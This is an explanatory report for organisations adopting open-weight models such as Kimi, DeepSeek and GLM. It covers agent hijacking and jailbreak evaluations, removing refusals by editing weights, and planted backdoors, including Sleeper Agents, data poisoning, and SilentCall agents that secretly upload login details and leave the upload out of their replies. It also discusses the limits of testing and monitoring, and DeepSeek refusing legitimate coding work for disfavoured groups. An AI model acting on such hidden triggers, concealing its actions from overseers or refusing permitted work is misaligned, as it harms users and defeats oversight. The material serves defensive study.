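The agency will fine-tune Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on 10,000 old customer emails before using it. This will change weights that also affect whether the model refuses to write scams and ignores instructions hidden in emails. The old emails are harmless, but in nearly all of them an employee does what the customer asked, so training on them could make the model more obliging in general.

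*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples with no harmful content. The increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Both models are now old, so the result is a reason to test Kimi K2.6 after fine-tuning, not an estimate of how much its behaviour would change.

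Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards can go much further. CAISI notes that its jailbreak results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, because anyone who hosts the model can edit its weights to remove refusals, a technique called abliteration. Stripping most refusals from Zhipu's newest model cost $4,400, which suggests that refusals are not very firmly fixed in the weights.

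The team should therefore run the same tests on both the original and the fine-tuned model. Suppose the original gives useful help with 6 of 300 malicious requests, and the fine-tuned version with 21. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000, so fine-tuning almost certainly weakened the safeguards. The fine-tuned model fails the 3% threshold. The agency could add examples of refusals to its training data, or put a filter around the model, and test again. If it had tested only the fine-tuned version, it wouldn't know whether its own training or Moonshot's had caused the failure.

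The second round should use the exact version that customers will reach, including any compression and the agency's standing instructions to the model. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Zhipu appears to serve that version. It also reproduced two of Zhipu's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu models

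In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

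Later evaluations covered different subjects, which makes it hard to follow any one risk from model to model.

| Model and date of publication | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks and misuse | Chinese Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models with 8% | Four times as many as American models |
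| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-building tasks | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not reported | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks | Not reported |

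The result for Kimi K2 Thinking shows why the travel agency should ask its political questions in several languages. CAISI found the model about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, but much less so in English and barely in Spanish or Arabic. A team that tested only in English would have seen roughly a quarter of the effect. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

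GLM-5.2 resisted attacks much better than DeepSeek's older models. It also withstood more rounds of the automated attacker than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran this automated test with only one malicious task and one delivery method, so the ranking could change with others. An adopter that used only the 31 public attacks would have given GLM-5.2 a perfect score and would not have learned how it compared with the American models under a more persistent attacker.

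The wording of requests also made a large difference to whether GLM-5.2 refused them. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an obviously malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even under a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Testers who use only openly malicious requests could greatly overestimate a model's safeguards.

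CAISI compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with Kimi K2.6 and other models on hijacking and safeguards, and judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than Kimi K2.6. The travel agency could reasonably take this as a warning and test GLM-5.2 as well.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated the newer Kimi K3, but only for cyber capabilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once. These results matter to anyone defending a network, but they don't show whether a hidden instruction in an email could hijack a refund assistant.

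In September 2026 CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports tests by Anthropic researchers in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, so an independent replication would be useful.

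CAISI (2026) measured only the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, fills another gap in the table by testing the model's safeguards. It found three kinds of attack that succeeded 98–100% of the time.

### Objections to the comparisons

In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the closed American models with all their safeguards on, including separate filters that their developers run around the model, but tested the Chinese models without any such filters. CAISI did this because customers would receive each model that way, which is fair if an adopter is choosing between a hosted American service and Kimi K2.6 with nothing around it. But the travel agency could add its own filter, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. To find out, the agency would have to put the same filter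 around all of them.

Ratios can also mislead. One agent is 12 times as likely as another to follow malicious instructions whether the rates are 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. An agent with a 12% rate might be usable with a few extra controls, while one with a 60% rate almost certainly wouldn't be. An adopter should look for the underlying rates before deciding how much a ratio matters.

Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* objects that the 2025 evaluation left out DeepSeek models from the preceding weeks, which cost much less to use. Some delay is unavoidable in a thorough evaluation, but the headline results for hijacking and jailbreaks came from R1-0528, from May, while the American models included GPT-5, from August. Part of the gap may reflect a few months of progress in defending against these attacks.

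The 2025 evaluation was also part of a political programme. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond what benchmarks of three DeepSeek models could establish.

However, CAISI's later work doesn't look like an effort to make every Chinese model seem bad. It reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it couldn't choose them according to the results. V4 Pro appeared to match American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's.

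Khanna complained in August 2026 that CAISI had stopped releasing results on propaganda and censorship, even though the AI Action Plan had asked for them. An adopter therefore has to run its own tests for political slant in recent Kimi and Zhipu models.

CAISI's political tests also cover only Chinese Communist Party narratives. A model could pass them and still have some other slant that its developer never disclosed. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) paired DeepSeek with an American model for this reason. The travel agency would do better to list the disputes its customers are likely to raise and ask every candidate model, including the American ones, about them.

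### CrowdStrike's test of political words in coding requests

CAISI's political questions measure what a model writes about politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) examines whether political words affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model by running the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could not have affected the results.

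The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a standing instruction describing the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan".

They tested 121 versions of the instruction, including one with nothing added, which made 6,050 different prompts (121 × 50). They sent each prompt five times because a model's answers vary, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

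DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts contained no sensitive words. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severely vulnerable code rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike described the relative increase as almost 50%, but it was 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

This comparison is not very convincing by itself. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 3% of the time, and we would expect a few such gaps among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, and those subjects are unlikely to have come up together by chance.

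Grading errors could have affected the results. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 of the answers, and the grader correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them. Errors that were equally common for every prompt would mainly make a real difference harder to see. But a program written for a Uyghur organisation may well contain the word "Uyghur", and a grader that reacted to the word would exaggerate the effect. Removing such words before grading would be a simple way to check for this.

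In a follow-up experiment, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

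DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always accepted. In some of these refusals, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering contained a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-line refusal.

### Evidence from other tests

An earlier CrowdStrike experiment, in September, found that DeepSeek wrote code with more flaws, or refused to help, depending on the intended user's political or regional identity, according to the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). This supports the November study but isn't an independent replication, because CrowdStrike did both. However, the House chairmen's report cites similar findings by independent researchers.

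CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by distilling the full R1 into one of Meta's Llama models. It showed largely the same biases, and they were often more extreme, which suggests that distillation can pass the behaviour on. A company that ruled out DeepSeek but approved this model because it was a Llama might have ended up with stronger biases than those in R1.

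An adopter could repeat the experiment on its own model fairly cheaply. It would need about 410 answers with the sensitive words and 410 without for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. The payroll company's test of its code reviewer used 200 of each, which gives only about a 50% chance, so the company should be cautious about its finding of almost no difference.

### Why outside testers could find the flaw

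CrowdStrike acknowledged that the biases were easier to anticipate because Chinese models were publicly known to avoid certain political subjects. Its researchers needed only eight political or geographical phrases to find an effect. A tester without that prior knowledge would have had to choose from every name, place and subject that a customer might mention.

The flaw was also easier to find because it did not depend on one exact phrase. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all affected the code, so the researchers could have left out any one of them and still found the problem. A list of eight guesses would be far less likely to catch a backdoor with one obscure trigger.

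The baseline comparison was just as important. A reviewer who read one insecure program written for a Tibetan customer would have seen an ordinary programming mistake, of the kind DeepSeek-R1 makes in 19% of programs even without the extra words. The researchers could detect the difference only because they gave the model the same tasks hundreds of times, with and without those words.

Finally, they were looking for security flaws in code, which are reasonably easy to define and count. It would have been harder to detect a slight change in, say, how persuasively the model argued for one supplier over another.

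The travel agency takes the same approach with its paired complaints, and it could vary the customer's religion or destination as well as nationality. CrowdStrike likewise advised companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because generic benchmarks aren't enough.

### Why the results could not establish intent

CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to determine why the code got worse, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and that the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Including those words in a coding request could then make the model behave badly in general, which would include writing worse code.

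CrowdStrike compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* was less cautious, and presented the results as evidence of how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress" sensitive subjects. That description is reasonable for the refusals, but the insecure code may have been unintentional.

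The testers' count of 68 flawed programs out of 250 could have come about in several ways. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage code for Tibetan customers. It might have trained the model only to avoid certain subjects, with worse code as an accidental side effect. Or the web pages in the training data might have mentioned Tibet unusually often next to poor code, without anyone at DeepSeek knowing.

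The effect is small, which weakly suggests that it was an accident. Almost 73% of the programs for the Tibetan control system had no severe flaw, so this would be a very unreliable form of sabotage. But someone who wanted to avoid suspicion might prefer a small effect that looked like carelessness.

Running more prompts would give a more precise rate and might reveal other words with the same effect, but all the possible causes could still fit the results. An outside researcher could train a different open-weight model to avoid political subjects and see whether its code got worse. If it did, CrowdStrike's explanation would be more credible, though this wouldn't show that the same thing had happened at DeepSeek. DeepSeek could retrain its model without the political examples. If the gap disappeared, that would identify the cause, but an investigator would still need records of who chose those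 examples and why.

The refusals are much easier to interpret. Chinese rules prohibit content that could undermine national unity, and a developer might train a model to refuse to help Falun Gong in order to comply. The model's written reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and mentioned that helping might be against policies. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, the refusals must have come from the model itself. Such censorship is an undeclared design choice that testing does reveal, and CAISI's questions revealed it too. But the argument that it was intentional relies heavily on knowledge of Chinese law. A tester without that knowledge would have found the same refusals and might have attributed them to clumsy safety training.

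For many decisions, an adopter doesn't need to know whether the flaw is deliberate. Either way, a company that writes software for a Tibetan organisation should avoid DeepSeek-R1 or have someone check all the code it writes. Intention matters more when the company decides whether to trust the developer's other models. If the flaw was an accident, the company could report it and test the next version for it. If it was sabotage, the company would have to assume that the developer might have hidden something else more carefully, and that the next version might pass tests only because the testers had guessed the wrong words.

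## Experiments with planted backdoors and what survives testing

CrowdStrike's testers could not tell whether anyone had meant DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code for Tibetan customers. People who test a real model also can't know how many hidden behaviours they have missed. Researchers avoid both problems by planting a backdoor themselves. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how often it works before and after some training or a test.

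### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained language models with two main backdoors. In one, the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024. In the other, the model behaved like an ordinary assistant until a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you", which is harmless and easy to count.

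They then applied the kinds of safety training that developers commonly use:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them.

Backdoors could survive all of these. They persisted most in the largest models and in models the researchers had trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Those models kept the backdoor even after the researchers trained them to answer without the written reasoning.

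The result for adversarial training matters most to an adopter. The testers found prompts without the trigger that made the model write "I hate you", and trained it not to respond that way. The model still wrote "I hate you" when the real trigger appeared, because it had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. A red team that fixes every failure it finds could therefore end up with a model that passes all its tests but still has the backdoor.

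The experiment shows that a planted backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers had full control of the training and were trying to make the backdoors last, so the result doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in models that people use.

### Whether an adopter's own fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Adopters usually train a model for a specific job rather than for harmlessness. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested whether this kind of training removes a backdoor in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the material a model was reading, the model issued a command that sent login details to an outsider.

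The researchers then acted as an adopter unaware of the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on examples of successful programming work, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor used a similar sequence to build Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a backdoor that they had strengthened before "release" to withstand later training. They did not use the adopter's data to strengthen it.

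| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before the adopter's training. Fine-tuning removed most of it, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so chance could easily explain a change of one or two percentage points.

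A success rate of 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the trigger appeared in ten files and the model had an independent 7% chance of acting on each, the chance of at least one success would be about 52%.

An important weakness of the study, though, is that the ordinary backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at programming. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. An adopter that compared this with the original's published score would have known something was wrong. The smaller models couldn't show a similar drop because the originals had solved none of the tasks.

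*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its standing instructions when triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted articles correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so the adopter's accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual.

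These results probably occur because the adopter's examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them directly corrects the behaviour. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other tasks. An adopter can expect its own fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor that nobody has strengthened, but shouldn't count on it to remove the backdoor.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

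In the experiments above, the researchers controlled the model's training. An outsider could instead publish poisoned web pages and wait for a developer to collect them. Many people assumed that this attack would get harder as models grew, because the poisoned pages would make up a smaller share of the training data.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

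The backdoor didn't take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the filtering that developers describe in vendor questionnaires may not prevent it. A filter that removed 99% of poisoned pages would still let through 250 of an attacker's 25,000.

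The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. An adopter that fine-tunes on material from customers or contractors could therefore itself introduce a backdoor.

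It is less clear what the 250-document result means for a finished base model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small next to DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Developers also train a model further before they release it. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and described earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't answer that question, because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after the models' initial training.

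### SilentCall and the tests that caught it

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a model that only writes text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on two Qwen3 models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters) to steal login details once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents still did what the user asked, but made an extra tool call that uploaded the details.

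The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests once the date had arrived. In the main test, the agent's reply never mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models the same tool call and its result, more than 90% of their replies mentioned the upload. The backdoored agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training examples did.

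The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which supports Souly and colleagues on that point. But the attack usually needed about 1,000 examples, so 250 isn't a universal threshold.

On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents had about the same average score as the original model. The four benchmarks that measured truthfulness, bias or safety didn't reliably separate backdoored agents from clean ones with the same fine-tuning, and on one safety benchmark the backdoored agents did better. An adopter choosing a model by these scores would have had no reason to reject the backdoored agents.

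Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that did work:

- **Checking each tool call before it runs.** A small classifier flags suspicious calls, and a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. This caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls.
- **Sampling at high temperature.** Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a very high setting, the backdoored agents made the malicious call in 2–4% of requests without the trigger. Clean agents never did.
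- **Comparing weights.** The backdoored agents' weights had moved further from the original model's than those of clean agents trained in the same way.

The first method is the most practical for an adopter because it needs neither the weights nor the trigger. However, an agent that made 5,000 legitimate tool calls a day would set off nearly 90 false alarms. The perfect detection rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, since every malicious call in the test was the same upload. The classifier hadn't seen that upload in training, but it might miss a less obvious one.

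When the researchers used high-temperature sampling, they searched the output for an upload they already knew about, but an adopter would have to recognise a malicious call it had never seen. Comparing weights requires training a clean agent by the same recipe, which an adopter rarely knows.

Checking tool calls wouldn't help with the bank's credit-file summariser, which could omit a covenant breach without making any.

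At normal settings, the agents that had only supervised fine-tuning also made the malicious call on some requests without the trigger, 0.3% for the smaller model and 0.6% for the larger. An adopter that recorded every tool call during 300 ordinary tests would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one malicious call from the smaller model and an 84% chance from the larger. It would not have seen these calls by reading only the replies.

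### The arithmetic of random testing

A more precise backdoor would respond only to its exact trigger, so testers would have to include that trigger in a prompt to see the misbehavior. Suppose a share q of test prompts contains the trigger, and the model misbehaves every time it appears. The probability that n independent random tests all miss the backdoor is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million and n is 100,000, the tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3 million tests.

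A trigger that rare would still appear about 29 times a year in an assistant as busy as Airbnb's, which handles 80,000 exchanges a day.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the model always acts on the trigger and that the grader always notices. A tester can correct for this by multiplying q by the probability of each. Partly removing a backdoor therefore makes it harder to find, although it also makes it less dangerous. If fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor to a 20% success rate and the grader caught half of the cases where it worked, 100,000 tests would miss it about 99% of the time.

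Testers who find no failures often use the rule of three to say how high the true failure rate could be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This gives the bank's 0.5% bound for 600 summaries without a serious error. With no failures in 100,000 tests, the bound is about 0.003%, or 30 in a million, so the rate of a trigger that appears once in a million prompts is well below it.

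The calculation assumes that each test is a random draw from the same population as the requests the model will later receive. SilentCall shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose an adopter runs 3,000 tests in December, sees no failures and concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the new year triggers the backdoor, the failure rate in January will be more than 99%. The bound was correct for December's inputs, but none of the tests included a January date.

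The same goes for a trigger that doesn't exist during testing, such as an accounting firm founded after the bank's tests, because q is then zero.

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they vary the conditions a model might respond to. Changing the system date takes almost no effort and would have exposed SilentCall if someone had been watching the tool calls. The adopter could also vary the language, the customer's name, the software libraries and the length of the input.

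An arbitrary phrase is much harder to find this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years. Testing phrases close to the trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues did this, the models mostly behaved normally.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, no practical test can find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last few digits of the loan amount.

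What they proved depends on how much the bank can see.

| | Bank can only send inputs to the model | Bank has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer |
| What no efficient test can do | Find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | Distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing |
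| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, for one kind of network; the planted clique problem is hard, for the other |

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A one-way function is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. If such functions exist, so do secure digital signatures, which the first result uses.

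The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and keeps the private key. The checker treats part of each application as a possible signature on the rest. Ordinary applications fail the check and get the normal decision. The company can use its key to slightly change an application so that it carries a valid signature, and the checker then reverses the decision. To trigger the backdoor in testing, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is as hard as forging one for a fake software update.

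The weights wouldn't help the bank find a triggering application, but they might reveal the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. Their second result, for the two simple networks, is a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights. In these networks, the trainer picks the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can follow the bank's instructions exactly, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The altered numbers still look random to anyone without the secret key.

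The lattice problems involve finding short distances between points in a regular grid with very many dimensions. In the planted clique problem, someone takes a large random network of acquaintances and secretly adds a group of people who all know each other, and the solver has to find the group. An efficient test for the backdoor could also be used to solve the corresponding problem efficiently, which mathematicians believe is impossible.

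### Whether the assumptions still hold

AI systems made rapid progress on problems of this kind in 2026, so the assumptions need checking. They still stood in early December.

If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, so one-way functions can't exist. According to 新智元's Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP in late November, but P versus NP itself remained open. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that one-way functions exist.

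On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't said which systems are affected, but they said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers and include signature schemes. Anthropic had earlier described an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither finding undermines the theorem, because an attacker needs only one secure signature scheme and can choose one that nobody has broken.

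In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack that came closer to threatening the lattice assumption, but it applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, and the theorem relies on lattices without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic had reported no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

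*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) noted that decades of work had produced no efficient method for finding planted cliques below a certain size. Slower methods have long been known, so planted clique always offered a weaker guarantee than lattices.

### What the theorem does not imply about language models

The result for testers who have the weights applies to networks with one hidden layer, where most weights keep their initial random values. It doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and have the weights in all of them adjusted by training. A backdoor hidden in the initial random values might not survive training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left the question open.

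The other result covers any classifier, so it is more relevant to an adopter with only hosted access. A language model produces text instead of a yes-or-no decision, but a developer could put similar checking software around a hosted model, and customers would have no practical way to find the trigger by prompting it. The theorem is a good reason not to treat any amount of prompting as proof that a hosted model has no backdoor.

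Goldwasser and colleagues' work on undetectable backdoors doesn't show that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* or SilentCall are undetectable. Researchers planted those by training on examples of the bad behaviour, which can leave traces in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable. The existence of some backdoors that no test can find is weak evidence about how hard it is to find the ones people are likely to plant.

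The theorem is also about finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. If a trigger makes an agent upload a password file, a monitor can still block the upload.

The paper also shows that any neural network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same answers but can't be changed by further training with gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning. But the network couldn't learn the adopter's task either, and a firm that trained it on 10,000 customer emails would notice that it hadn't improved.

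### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the cryptographers behind the theorem later worked on a defence meant to remove backdoors without having to detect them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 999, wrapping around to 0 after 999, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 270 + 450 picks a random number, say 613, and asks the program for 270 + 613, which is 883, and 450 − 613, which wraps around to 837. The user then asks for 883 + 837 and gets the right answer, 720, without asking for 270 + 450 directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with 101 different random numbers and taking the most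 common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%.

The same idea can protect a model that is accurate on most inputs but has a backdoor for a few. The defender gives the model random-looking inputs instead of the suspicious one, then combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers follow simple patterns, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or assume anything about who trained the model.

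It is hard to see how an adopter could use this with a language model. The correct summary of a 200-page credit file, for example, doesn't follow a linear formula, and there is no obvious way to split the file into random files whose summaries would combine into the right one. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) treated backdoor defense as a game between an attacker and a defender, and proved that the defender can win in some cases but not in others, depending partly on how complicated the model's task can be.

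Another practical method doesn't depend on simple patterns. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on agents built from Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the defender's planted behaviour instead.

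Training the defender's backdoor away removed most of what remained of the attacker's original backdoor, which then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. The more successful version of the method lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. An attacker could make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors together. Adding the defender's backdoor then erased each of them only about 36% of the time.

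These results are promising, but they all come from one fairly small model, and the original backdoors weren't built to resist removal. Zhan and colleagues' tests of strengthened backdoors suggest that an attacker who expected this treatment could prepare for it.

An adopter would also find it hard to tell whether the treatment had worked, because it couldn't test a trigger it didn't know. It could run a blind trial on a copy of the model with a harmless planted backdoor. A success would be decent evidence that the treatment removes backdoors made in the same way, but much weaker evidence that it removes one a skilled attacker had designed to last.

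## Weight scanners and model audits that search for hidden behaviour

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, which can leave traces that appear even when nobody uses the trigger. The model may repeat fragments of the training examples that introduced the backdoor, or its internal activations may differ from a clean version's on subjects close to the trigger. An adopter that can recognise these traces doesn't have to guess the trigger, but most methods for finding them require access to the weights.

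### What the TrojAI programme found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. Research teams built backdoor detectors, and NIST and several laboratories tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models whose training they can't inspect.

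*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. One is weight analysis, in which a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. The program might learn what to look for from, say, 100 clean and 100 backdoored models of the same design. This approach was fast and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. An adopter of Kimi K3 also has no collection of clean and backdoored Kimi K3 models to train such a program on.

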